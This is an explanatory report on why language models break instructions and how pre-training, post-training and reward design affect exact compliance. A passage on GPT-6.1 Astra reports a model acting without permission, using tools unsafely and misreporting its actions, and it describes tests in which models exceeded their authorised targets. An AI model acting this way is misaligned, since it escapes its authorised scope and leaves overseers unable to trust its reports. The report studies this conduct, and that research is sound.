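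Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for completing long tasks in practice. A real agent may have many possible actions, and it may depart from its plan and still succeed. Fine-tuning on the task could also change the results.

The researchers also looked for self-conditioning outside their test by reading descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, an agent got stuck rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are weak evidence that self-conditioning caused the failures. An agent may repeat a mistake because it saw its earlier one, or because it still has the misunderstanding that led to the first.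 Telling these apart would require editing the agent's history, as the researchers did with the running sum.

Real tasks also break the formula's second assumption, since people and software can often undo mistakes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves both the agent's context and the state of its environment at regular points. After a failure, the agent can return to an earlier point and continue with information from the failed attempt. This raised several models' success rates on long engineering tasks. Restoring the environment matters because if an agent has deleted the wrong file, removing the deletion from its context doesn't bring the file back.

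Letting models recover from errors can also help them solve longer puzzles. *LEAD* (2026) attributes failures on long puzzles mainly to execution and concludes that models need to split such tasks into parts. But strict splitting stopped working on Checkers Jumping beyond size 11. With a method designed to let it recover from errors, o4-mini reached size 13. If *LEAD* measures size as Shojaee and colleagues do, by the number of checkers of each colour, that is an increase from 143 moves to 195.

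Newer models still perform worse when the information for a task is split across several messages instead of given in one. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes tests by Philippe Laban and his team in which the drop in performance was 33%, down from 39% in earlier models. The model doesn't have the full instructions at the start of these tests, so some of the loss may come from guessing too early rather than from poor execution.

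*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists it as an open question whether reliability over long horizons improves with scale. It also warns that researchers struggle to separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software. In Meyerson and colleagues' experiment, for example, a modest model completed a million moves only because other software divided the work, counted the votes and passed the position from one call to the next.

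## Why does a model break an instruction that it can repeat back?

In the running-sum test, the rule for updating the total stays in the prompt, so a model that gets the total wrong could still copy out the rule. Similarly, a model that has just used "steel" three times in response to the mug prompt will usually give the right answer if the owner asks what the limit was. But repeating an instruction only requires copying text, so a correct repetition rules out little more than a lost or misread prompt.

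A model that can repeat an instruction back may still break it for any of four reasons. It may be unable to do what the instruction asks, or habits from training may override the instruction. The instruction may also affect the model's internal state too weakly to control the output. Finally, the model may prioritize another goal, such as writing a description that reads well. The cause can differ from one failure to the next, and several causes can contribute to the same failure.

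### The operation is too hard

Some constraints are difficult because of how language models read and generate text. A model receives tokens rather than letters. If "steel" is a single token, nothing in the input shows that it contains two e's, so the model must have learned the spelling during training. Exact lengths are difficult because the model generates text from left to right and can't go back to delete a word. To end a sentence naturally on its eighth word, it has to head towards an ending several words earlier. A ban on commas poses neither problem, because the model only has to avoid tokens that contain a comma at each step.

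GPT-4o's results fit this account fairly well. Harada and colleagues measured how often the model followed each of their instruction types when the prompt contained no other instructions.

| Instruction given alone | GPT-4o's success rate |
|---|---|
| Use no commas | 1.00 |
| Include a title | 1.00 |
| Use a keyword a set number of times | 0.96 |
| Avoid the given keywords | 0.95 |
| Number of paragraphs | 0.87 |
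| Number of characters | 0.81 |
| Number of sentences | 0.73 |
| Count of a specific character | 0.62 |

GPT-4o did worst at counting a specific character, as we'd expect, since its input isn't split into individual letters. But it nearly always used keywords the right number of times, so miscounting probably isn't why a model uses "steel" a third time in a short description.

A model that fails a task may still be able to do it, though. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) points out that models often fail a task and then do it correctly once the user rewords the request. A model that succeeds much more often than chance must be able to perform the operation. The models in Zhan and colleagues' experiment often hit an exact word count, so inability can't explain why they hit it much less often with some wordings.

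Training can also raise scores that seem stuck at a fixed limit. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the small Tülu model for about a day on constraints that IFBench doesn't contain. Its success rate rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on IFBench's word-level rules, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting rules. Counting might therefore be closer to a real limit for this model, although a Qwen model of similar size reached 67.7% after the same kind of training.

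Another approach is to score competence and obedience separately. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a study of how models represent instructions, records whether an answer is correct and whether it is the type the instruction asked for. If a prompt asks for only the name of Australia's capital, a model that replies "Sydney" has followed the instruction but got the fact wrong, while one that replies with a paragraph about Canberra knows the fact but hasn't followed the instruction. Most models in the study gave the right type of answer more than half the time on most tasks.

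This method doesn't work for "use exactly eight words", where the form of the answer is the whole task. A better test is to remove everything else from the prompt and ask many times, in the clearest wording, for any sentence of eight words. A model that can't count the words will still fail, probably more often as the requested number grows. It should stop failing once it can run a program that counts them.

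### Training habits override the request

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can depart from what training has taught them. It uses requests that take no special skill, such as giving a wrong answer to an easy question or leaving out paragraph breaks. The researchers had worked on example answers for supervised fine-tuning and noticed that annotators aim for answers that are correct, readable and neatly laid out. They listed these conventions and wrote instructions that reverse them.

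The resulting benchmark has eight types of request, including requests for code without comments, text with deliberate flaws, wrong answers, and unconventional formatting, such as advice without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated more from them, and experts reviewed the results, leaving 506 questions in English and 506 in Chinese. Language models graded the replies. At first, their scores matched expert-verified scores 88% of the time. The researchers raised this to 98% by choosing a separate judge and grading template for each type.

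The table gives English scores for six of the 22 models.

| Model | All eight types | Wrong answers | Unconventional formatting | Code without comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 76% | 79% | 68% | 83% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 74% | 75% | 73% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 67% | 90% | 47% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65% | 33% | 72% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 31% | 45% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 40% | 22% | 22% | 85% |

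GPT-4.1 can write a false sentence, so inability is a poor explanation for its 31%. Ordinary tests of instruction following can miss the problem. Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but 13th or lower on this benchmark. Models that think before answering mostly did better, which the researchers say is partly because they can plan and correct a draft.

Habits evidently differ in strength. Qwen3-235B Instruct had the lowest overall score of these six models but the highest score for leaving comments out of code. The benchmark didn't include base models, so it can't show that post-training created the habits. They may come from pre-training, since most of the code and advice in that data probably follows the same conventions.

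Some low scores have causes other than habit. GPT-OSS-120B handled unconventional formatting about as well as GPT-5, but when asked to give wrong answers, it did so only 33% of the time in English and 14% in Chinese. A general reliance on habit would have lowered its formatting score too, so it may prioritize accuracy over the request. The overall scores also include "Question Correction" tasks, in which the question itself is faulty. These seem to test whether a model detects the fault rather than whether it follows an explicit instruction. Claude Opus 4 scored 30% on them, which lowered its total considerably.

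A tester can check whether a model breaks an instruction out of habit by also giving it the opposite instruction. For example, writing without paragraph breaks is no harder than writing with them, so a model that obeys only the request for breaks is probably following a habit. If so, its failed replies should also look like the ones it gives when the prompt doesn't mention paragraphs.

### The instruction is represented but too weak

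A model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these activations. In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model would obey an instruction, using activations from before it began its reply.

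They measured the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On new tasks with familiar types of instruction, the probes' AUROC was between about 0.74 and 0.88. On unfamiliar types, the probes did little better than guessing, so they hadn't detected a general sign that a model was about to break an instruction.

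The pattern the probes found was linked to how the prompt was phrased, which fits the effects of wording described earlier. When Heo and colleagues shifted activations in the direction associated with success, compliance rose by only 2 to 6 percentage points.

Later work gives reasons to be cautious about accurate probes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes probes that predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. The best scored 0.97, but a prediction from surface features of the prompts still scored about 0.80. The paper also argues that such a signal should be expected, because a model that produces both outcomes must encode the difference somewhere. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) similarly compares probes that predict success before generation with a predictor that uses only the prompt's word count.

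Even a probe that passes such checks can't show why the model fails, because it might only be detecting that the model can't do the task. Researchers get better evidence from activation steering, where they change the activations during generation and observe how the output changes.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, ran each request with and without an added instruction, such as one to reply in JSON. They subtracted the model's activations at the end of the prompt without the instruction from those with it, then averaged the differences over many requests to get a direction that represents the instruction. They added a multiple of this direction to the activations at one layer while the model generated new replies. For format instructions, they chose the multiple that brought the activations to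 the average level they had when the instruction was present.

Without a written instruction, four small models met the format constraints about 10% of the time by accident. Steering raised this to about 30%, so the steering directions did represent something about the instructions. With the instruction in the prompt, the models complied between 60% and 90% of the time, and steering clearly improved two of the four. Steering is unlikely to give a model a new skill, so the models could probably have complied in at least some of the cases where they failed, but the written instruction had too little influence.

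The results on length are harder to interpret. Stolfo and colleagues derived a steering direction from requests to be brief. As they increased its weight, one model's reply to a request for a film plot shrank from 324 words to 81 and then 23. Steering also helped the model stay within limits of one to five sentences, but the model may not have counted any better, because a shorter reply is less likely to exceed a maximum.

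Adding the direction derived from "do not use this word" made the banned word more likely, presumably because the instruction has to mention it. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this by deriving a direction for including the word and subtracting it. In one example, a user asked about the steps for documenting something and banned the word "step". The model used "steps" anyway, but left it out when the researchers subtracted the direction. Written bans can still work, though. GPT-4o avoided forbidden keywords 95% of the time in Harada and colleagues' test.

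Training results also suggest that some instructions have too little influence on a model's output. In *MulDimIF* (2025), reinforcement learning on 7,906 prompts containing many constraints made models better at following instructions, mainly by changing attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. These changes made the models more sensitive to constraints.

A model can break an instruction because the instruction has too little influence on its output or because a strong habit overrides it. Strengthening the instruction could correct either failure. Habits should mainly interfere with requests that go against a convention, while a weak instruction should also fail on arbitrary requests that conflict with no convention, such as including the word "lantern". Repeating a weak instruction near the end of the prompt should help.

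When a model breaks an instruction, we may need to look inside the model to tell whether the instruction was too weak or the model was unable to follow it. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) uses probes to look for answers in a model's intermediate layers. If a probe finds the right answer but the output is wrong, the model had the information and failed to use it.

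### Another goal takes priority

Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that must not use any word twice. Recipes normally repeat words such as "the" and "add", so obeying the rule makes the recipe worse. Many models prioritise the quality of the recipe over the rule, while models that the researchers trained with rewards for meeting constraints tended to do the opposite.

Breaking an instruction has more serious consequences when the instruction limits what an agent may do. On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and misreported its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head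 of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Inability is an unlikely explanation, because leaving a tool alone takes no skill. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. A model that gives completion too much priority would finish more tasks and also break more limits. Training that rewards only finished tasks could cause this behavior, which is a form of reward hacking.

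However, these accounts don't specify how explicit the limits were. If the test prompts left the model to infer what it was allowed to do, some of the failures were errors of judgement rather than failures to follow a clear instruction.

Results for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, depended heavily on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and an opportunity to go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond it 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in all settings.

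OpenAI planned to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at staying within its limits. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) covers the new model's prices and its gains over GPT-6 Astra on professional work, but not whether it stays within its authorised scope. Those gains don't show whether it does, since GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved at completing tasks while getting worse at staying within its limits.

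One way to test whether a model breaks an instruction because it puts another goal first is to tell it which goal matters more. If the prompt says that a clumsy recipe is fine but a repeated word isn't, a model that had put the quality of the recipe first should comply more often, while a model that can't keep track of the words it has used should do no better. Compliance might also improve because the emphasis overcomes a habit, but a habit should appear even when obeying the instruction wouldn't make the answer any worse.

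### The same score can need different remedies

Suppose two models each obey "use 'steel' exactly twice" in 60% of product descriptions. Model A always prioritizes the rule but can carry it out only 60% of the time. Model B can always carry it out but prioritizes it only 60% of the time, and otherwise repeats the word wherever that makes the sentence read better. The compliance rate is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the chance that a model can carry out the rule and *w* is the chance that it prioritizes the rule, assuming the two are independent.

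| Model | Can carry out the rule (*a*) | Gives it priority (*w*) | Complies now | Complies if *a* rises to 1 | Complies if *w* rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 100% |

Model A needs help with the operation, such as a word-counting tool or practice at counting, and telling it that the rule is important wouldn't help. Model B can already count the words, so it needs a prompt that ranks the two goals or training that rewards it for keeping the rule. For an agent like GPT-6.1 Astra, the developer can also block access to anything outside the permitted scope, so that the limit doesn't depend on the model's priorities. Greater ability wouldn't solve the agent's problem, and could make it worse by giving the agent more ways around an obstacle.

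A compliance score measures only the product of *a* and *w*, so separating them requires a second measurement. The shop owner could ask the model for any two sentences that use "steel" exactly twice, without requiring it to describe a product or keep to a style. If it succeeds 80% of the time, *a* is about 0.8, and a compliance rate of 60% on real descriptions implies that *w* is about 0.75. This estimate probably overstates how much priority contributes to the failures, because the rule is easier to follow in two plain sentences than in a full description.

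The Tülu model may likewise have improved on word-level rules because training taught it to follow them, or because training made it prioritise them over the task. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models trained this way favoured constraints over tasks, so some of the gain probably came from changed priorities. To find out how much, they would need to test the rules without a competing task, before and after training.

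## How much does pre-training decide?

When training on constraints raises a model's score, pre-training may account for some of the gain, because post-training builds on what the base model has already learned. Two questions help separate the contributions: what a base model can do when simply given an instruction, and whether a larger or better base model follows clear instructions more reliably than another after the same post-training.

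Most of the well-known studies have people or a language model judge which of two replies is better. This tests general helpfulness, so a reply can do well while breaking an instruction. A lively 104-word description of the mug would probably beat a dull 90-word one, even though the owner set a limit of 100 words.

### What a base model does with an instruction

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes sample replies from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, and InstructGPT, its post-trained version. One prompt contained a news article about unemployment and asked for two bullet points, each starting with a dash and a capital letter and ending with a full stop. GPT-3 wrote three more paragraphs of the article, while InstructGPT produced two clumsy bullet points in the right format.

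GPT-3 may have been able to write bullet points but given a higher probability to more news. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on smaller models. It compared the probability a model gave to the right answer for an instruction with the probability it gave to an answer written for a different instruction. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave the right answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and answers. So the base model could already match answers to instructions, although it rarely generated such answers by itself.

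If a model already learns to follow instructions in pre-training, it shouldn't take much to draw the behaviour out. Hewitt and colleagues tried several methods that seem too crude to work. In one, they trained the model on about 1,000 answers with the instructions deleted. In others, they trained it on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from titles. In another, they skipped training and adjusted the base model's probabilities with three hand-written rules. A language model then compared the replies with those of an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

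| Change to Llama 2 7B | Win rate against the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Training on answers without instructions | 43.3% |
| Training on maths word problems only | 23.7% |
| Training on poems only | 22.9% |
| Training on short Python programs only | 16.9% |
| Training on recipes only | 14.6% |
| Training on chess games only | 2.1% |
| Three rules and no training | 24.4% |

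The model trained on poems used ordinary prose to answer a question about the names of US states. Only the model trained on chess failed completely, because it replied to almost everything with chess moves.

The result from the three rules is the most informative. One rule makes the reply more likely to end as it gets longer, another changes the probabilities of 15 words throughout, and the last discourages repetition. None of them depends on the prompt, so anything in the reply that suits the instruction must come from the base model.

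However, these figures all measure general quality and don't show whether any of the models would respect a word limit. The rule against repetition would even conflict with a prompt that requires "steel" exactly twice.

A better prompt alone can also improve a base model's answers. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, a fixed prompt with a few example exchanges, placed before every request. It greatly reduced the gap in answer quality between base models and their post-trained versions. Ouyang and colleagues had seen a smaller effect with GPT-3. People preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples.

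*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* also reports that base and post-trained models agree on the most likely next token at most positions. Hewitt and colleagues give the figure as 77.7%. Exact compliance can depend on very few tokens, so even a light adjustment from post-training can affect it. At that rate of agreement, the models would differ at about 22 tokens in a 100-token description, and just one of those could add a third "steel".

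### Are a thousand examples enough?

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for the importance of pre-training. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. People rated its replies as equal to or better than those of the April 2023 version of GPT-4 in 43% of comparisons. From this, Zhou and colleagues argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with users. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

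The main result again concerns preference. Zhou and colleagues also judged 50 replies themselves and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt, but a problem they describe in an appendix is more relevant. In early tests, the model couldn't consistently follow prompts that specified the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points. They added six training examples with format constraints, including a product page with the sections "Highlights", "About the Product" and "How to Use". The model then did much better on the few structured prompts they tried. It could write a marketing plan with five required sections, although no training example was a marketing plan.

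This result offers some support to both sides. Six examples can hardly teach a model what a marketing plan is, so that knowledge must have come from pre-training. But a thousand good examples of other kinds hadn't been enough to make the model follow a stated structure reliably.

Later work suggests that exact compliance needs more post-training data than helpfulness does. Zhou and colleagues found that training a smaller model on up to 16 times as many examples from one source did not make its answers more helpful, as judged by another language model. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared small, carefully selected training sets with the full data they came from. The small sets improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but the full data gave better results on IFEval. The paper's explanation is that models need to see a wide range of instructions to learn to obey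 them. This fits Pyatkin and colleagues' finding that models can learn constraints one type at a time.

Training on general examples can also leave other abilities unused. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), a base model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples did far worse on maths and multi-step reasoning than one trained on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. These tests measure whether answers are correct, so they provide little evidence about how well models follow instructions.

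### A small trained model against a large untrained one

InstructGPT is the standard evidence that post-training matters more than size. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the models' replies, then used the answers and rankings to train GPT-3 models of three sizes. The contractors preferred the replies of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter base model.

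This comparison varies both size and post-training, since the small model is post-trained and the large one isn't. It shows that post-training can outweigh a hundredfold difference in size when people judge the replies, but size may still matter between models that have both been post-trained. The contractors also recorded whether replies met explicit constraints, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less", and the post-trained models met them more often. But the paper's main chart of those ratings combines all three sizes, so we can't tell from it whether the smallest post-trained model met constraints more often than the largest base model.

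Another result suggests that it might not have. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT models in four sizes on the simple task of removing offensive words from a sentence. The table gives their accuracy.

| Approximate size | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

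On this task, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT succeeded 2.5% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, although people preferred the smaller model. Size mattered far more than post-training, which made little difference at any one size, and the gap between the two largest models is small enough to be chance. The task is narrow, and the InstructGPT models that OpenAI offered to customers may have differed from those in Ouyang and colleagues' experiments. Still, of these early studies, this one comes closest to testing exact compliance.

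Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) found in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* that the effect of instruction tuning depends on the size of the pre-trained model. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 language datasets rewritten as instructions, and called the result FLAN. On kinds of task absent from its training, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The same training helped large models on unfamiliar tasks but hurt small ones. The scores measured whether answers were correct, for example when judging whether one sentence follows from another. They did not measure general helpfulness or whether the models obeyed limits on the form of an answer.

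A model no longer needs 100 billion parameters to follow simple instructions. Qwen3-4B, with four billion, passes most of IFEval's prompts. The tests differ, but the size required has clearly fallen, and better pre-training, better post-training or both could be responsible.

### Size and reliability within a family

Models from one family are easier to compare because the developer usually trains them in similar ways. Dong and colleagues found that larger models were generally more reliable on IFEval++, where a model must pass all ten related versions of a prompt. Three Qwen3 models illustrate the pattern:

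| Model | Parameters | Original prompt | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 58.0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 85.2% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 87.6% | 58.8% |

Between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, each doubling in size added about 10 percentage points on the original prompts and 11 on all ten. Doubling from 4 to 8 billion added only 2.4 points on the original prompts but 6.3 on all ten, so a buyer who looked only at ordinary IFEval scores could easily conclude that the 8-billion-parameter model wasn't worth the extra cost. Similarly, in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test, larger models stayed accurate for more steps, even though most of the smaller ones could already do a single step.

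The trend has an exception, since Qwen3-14B passed all ten prompts more often than Qwen3-32B, although it scored lower on the original prompts. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that size stops mattering for reliability above some threshold. One pair of models is weak evidence for this, especially if the developer post-trained the two differently.

Post-training can matter as much as size. Llama 3.1 70B and its successor of the same size differ by 13.9 points, over twice the gain from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference between the Llama models to training methods.

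### The same post-training on different base models

Giving several base models identical post-training and comparing how well they follow instructions would isolate the effect of pre-training. Pyatkin and colleagues came close to this when they ran the same reinforcement learning on three base models, with a program checking the constraints. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.2 on IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.8 and OLMo 2 scored 70.4. (The paper's text calls the third model Qwen3-8B, but its results table labels it OLMo 2.) The order was the same when the training started from post-trained versions of these models.

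If the third model is about as large as the others, as seems likely, size can't explain a gap of nearly 18 points. Something in the pre-training apparently left OLMo 2 less able to benefit from the same constraint training. But Llama and Qwen scored almost the same, despite having different developers and data. Perhaps pre-training only has to be good enough, after which the constraint training determines the score. It's hard to conclude more from three models and a test that is close to saturated. We also can't tell how much each base model improved, because Pyatkin and colleagues didn't score them before training. Base models lack a chat template, the fixed layout that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins.

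*Instructions are all you need* (2025) applies one reinforcement learning method to models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and reports the largest gain, 21.6% on IFEval, for the smallest Qwen model. Small models can evidently improve without more pre-training. However, these models had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't hold post-training fixed.

### Why there is no clean answer

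Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include instruction data in pre-training, so a "base model" may already have been trained on thousands of instructions with good answers. If so, it is less surprising that a little extra training, or three rules, can bring out instruction-following. They couldn't rule out such data for Llama 2, so they repeated their experiments on an early OLMo model whose developers hadn't intentionally included any. Training on answers alone gave almost the same win rate, 43.7%, so deliberate instruction data doesn't seem necessary for the effect. Some instruction data could still have entered by accident, since web pages contain plenty of questions and answers.

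Instruction data also complicates Pyatkin and colleagues' comparison. Llama and Qwen might have outperformed OLMo 2 because they learned more about language, or because they had seen more instructions before post-training officially began. In the second case, the difference comes from training that most people would count as post-training, done at an earlier stage.

The other obstacle is that the companies with the largest models don't publish comparisons in which only the base model changes. *INFUSER* (2026), a study of how models can improve their own reasoning, used OLMo-3 instead of Qwen3 for one experiment because Qwen3's post-training is private. That post-training may combine fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and imitation of a larger model, which makes further gains hard to attribute. OLMo-3's developers released their recipe and instruction data. The secrecy also limits the comparison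 of sizes in the Qwen3 table, because we don't know that all three models had the same post-training.

So far, researchers have run their own matched comparisons mostly on small models. *TinyHelen's First Curriculum* (2025) crossed two pre-training datasets with two instruction datasets to produce four models, the right design for separating the effects of the two stages. But each model had only 14 million parameters and was trained on simplified language, so the results can't establish how much pre-training decides in models thousands of times larger.

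Even identical post-training might not be a fair test, because settings that suit one base model can be wrong for another. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights, and Hewitt and colleagues set it about three times as high for Llama 2 as for OLMo. A convincing experiment would tune such settings separately for each base model, keep the instruction data the same, and test the models on constraints that none of them had been trained on.

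## What does post-training add, and what does it cost?

Post-training for exact instruction following usually combines three methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers, and RLVR, in which a program scores the answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, applies them in that order, as does the Tülu 3 recipe. All three adjust the same weights, but each draws different information from a prompt.

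### Three ways to train on the mug prompt

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on a good answer to each prompt. For the mug prompt, that could be the reply from the start of this report with "steel" deleted from its last sentence. Training raises the probability of each token in this answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Every token has equal weight, so the number of "steel"s is treated as no more important than the choice of "trains" over "buses". The model can learn to follow the requested count only from many examples with different keywords and counts.

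DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. The corrected reply could be the chosen answer, and the original, with its third "steel", the rejected one. DPO trains on such pairs directly, without first building a reward model, which is a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −ln σ(β × (Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected)).

Here Δ is how much training has changed the log-probability of an answer, β is a fixed setting, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer's Δ rises relative to the rejected answer's. It depends only on the difference between the two, so training can make both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls more. The two mug replies are identical up to the third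 "steel", so the changes for the earlier words cancel out and the training concentrates on the mistake. But pairs usually come from separate attempts and differ throughout.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own replies, and a script counts the words, commas and occurrences of a given word, such as "steel". Nobody has to supply an answer, so a developer can use any prompt with constraints that code can check, including prompts that no existing model answers well.

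### One group of four replies

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for reinforcement learning. The model generates a group of replies to one prompt, and a program checks each one and assigns it a reward. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The algorithm changes the model's weights to make replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, then repeats this with the updated model.

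Suppose the model writes four replies to the mug prompt. The table shows their advantages under two reward rules.

| Reply | Share of constraints met | Advantage (average 0.67) | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage (average 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: valid | 1.00 | +0.33 | 1 | +0.75 |
| B: "steel" three times | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| C: one comma | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| D: "steel" three times and a comma | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.25 |

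If the reward is the share of constraints met, the update makes A more likely and D less likely, and doesn't directly affect B or C. An all-or-nothing reward discourages B and C as strongly as D, although they met more of the constraints. Mehta and Chen (2026) use a compromise in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*. Their reward is (*c* + 0.5*a*) / 1.5, where *c* is the share of constraints met and *a* is 1 if the reply meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. The advantages would then be +0.47 for A, −0.08 for B and C, and −0.31 for D.

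Each token in a reply gets the same advantage, so the update also makes D's harmless words less likely. This should mostly even out over many groups, because the same words appear in good replies too. The original GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a step Mehta and Chen leave out. Many versions add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

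When every reply in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is common when prompts are too hard. With an all-or-nothing reward and a 1% success rate, all 16 replies in a group fail 85% of the time. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by adding constraints to a prompt until a model's pass rate on it falls within a chosen range. With only 3,625 such prompts, the method raised Qwen2.5-32B's IFEval score from 79.5% to 87.4%.

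### What training on constraints added

Pyatkin and colleagues call their version IF-RLVR. They attached constraints to requests from a public SFT dataset, using IFEval's 25 types and 29 new types that appear in neither IFEval nor IFBench. The eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 rose from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to about 45 on IFBench. The last score is 45.9 in the paper's text but 44.6 in its table. The table lists 45.9 for a Qwen model, so the text may have the wrong model's score. The comparison slightly understates the gain, because training started from an earlier version of Tülu, after SFT and DPO, which scored 81.1 on IFEval and 25.5 on IFBench.

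Training worked better with up to five or six constraints per prompt than with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two. This may be because more constraints give the replies in a group more ways to earn different rewards, but the experiment didn't test this.

Training on a range of numbers that excluded the test's values lowered scores, but training on a wider range that included them did not. Models trained on the wider range did about as well as those trained on exactly the test's range, and often better. A developer who can't predict which word limits users will set can therefore train on a broad range of them.

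Pyatkin and colleagues also removed whole categories of constraint from the training data. The IFEval score fell the most when they removed length or keyword constraints. It hardly changed, staying at about 90%, when they removed constraints on format or on upper and lower case. The Tülu model already obeyed nearly all the format constraints before this training and had little left to learn, so this result is weak evidence of transfer from one kind of constraint to another.

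The researchers compared DPO with GRPO using the same prompts and checking programs for both. For the DPO pairs, they sampled answers from five other models and paired an answer that met every constraint with one that didn't.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
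| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

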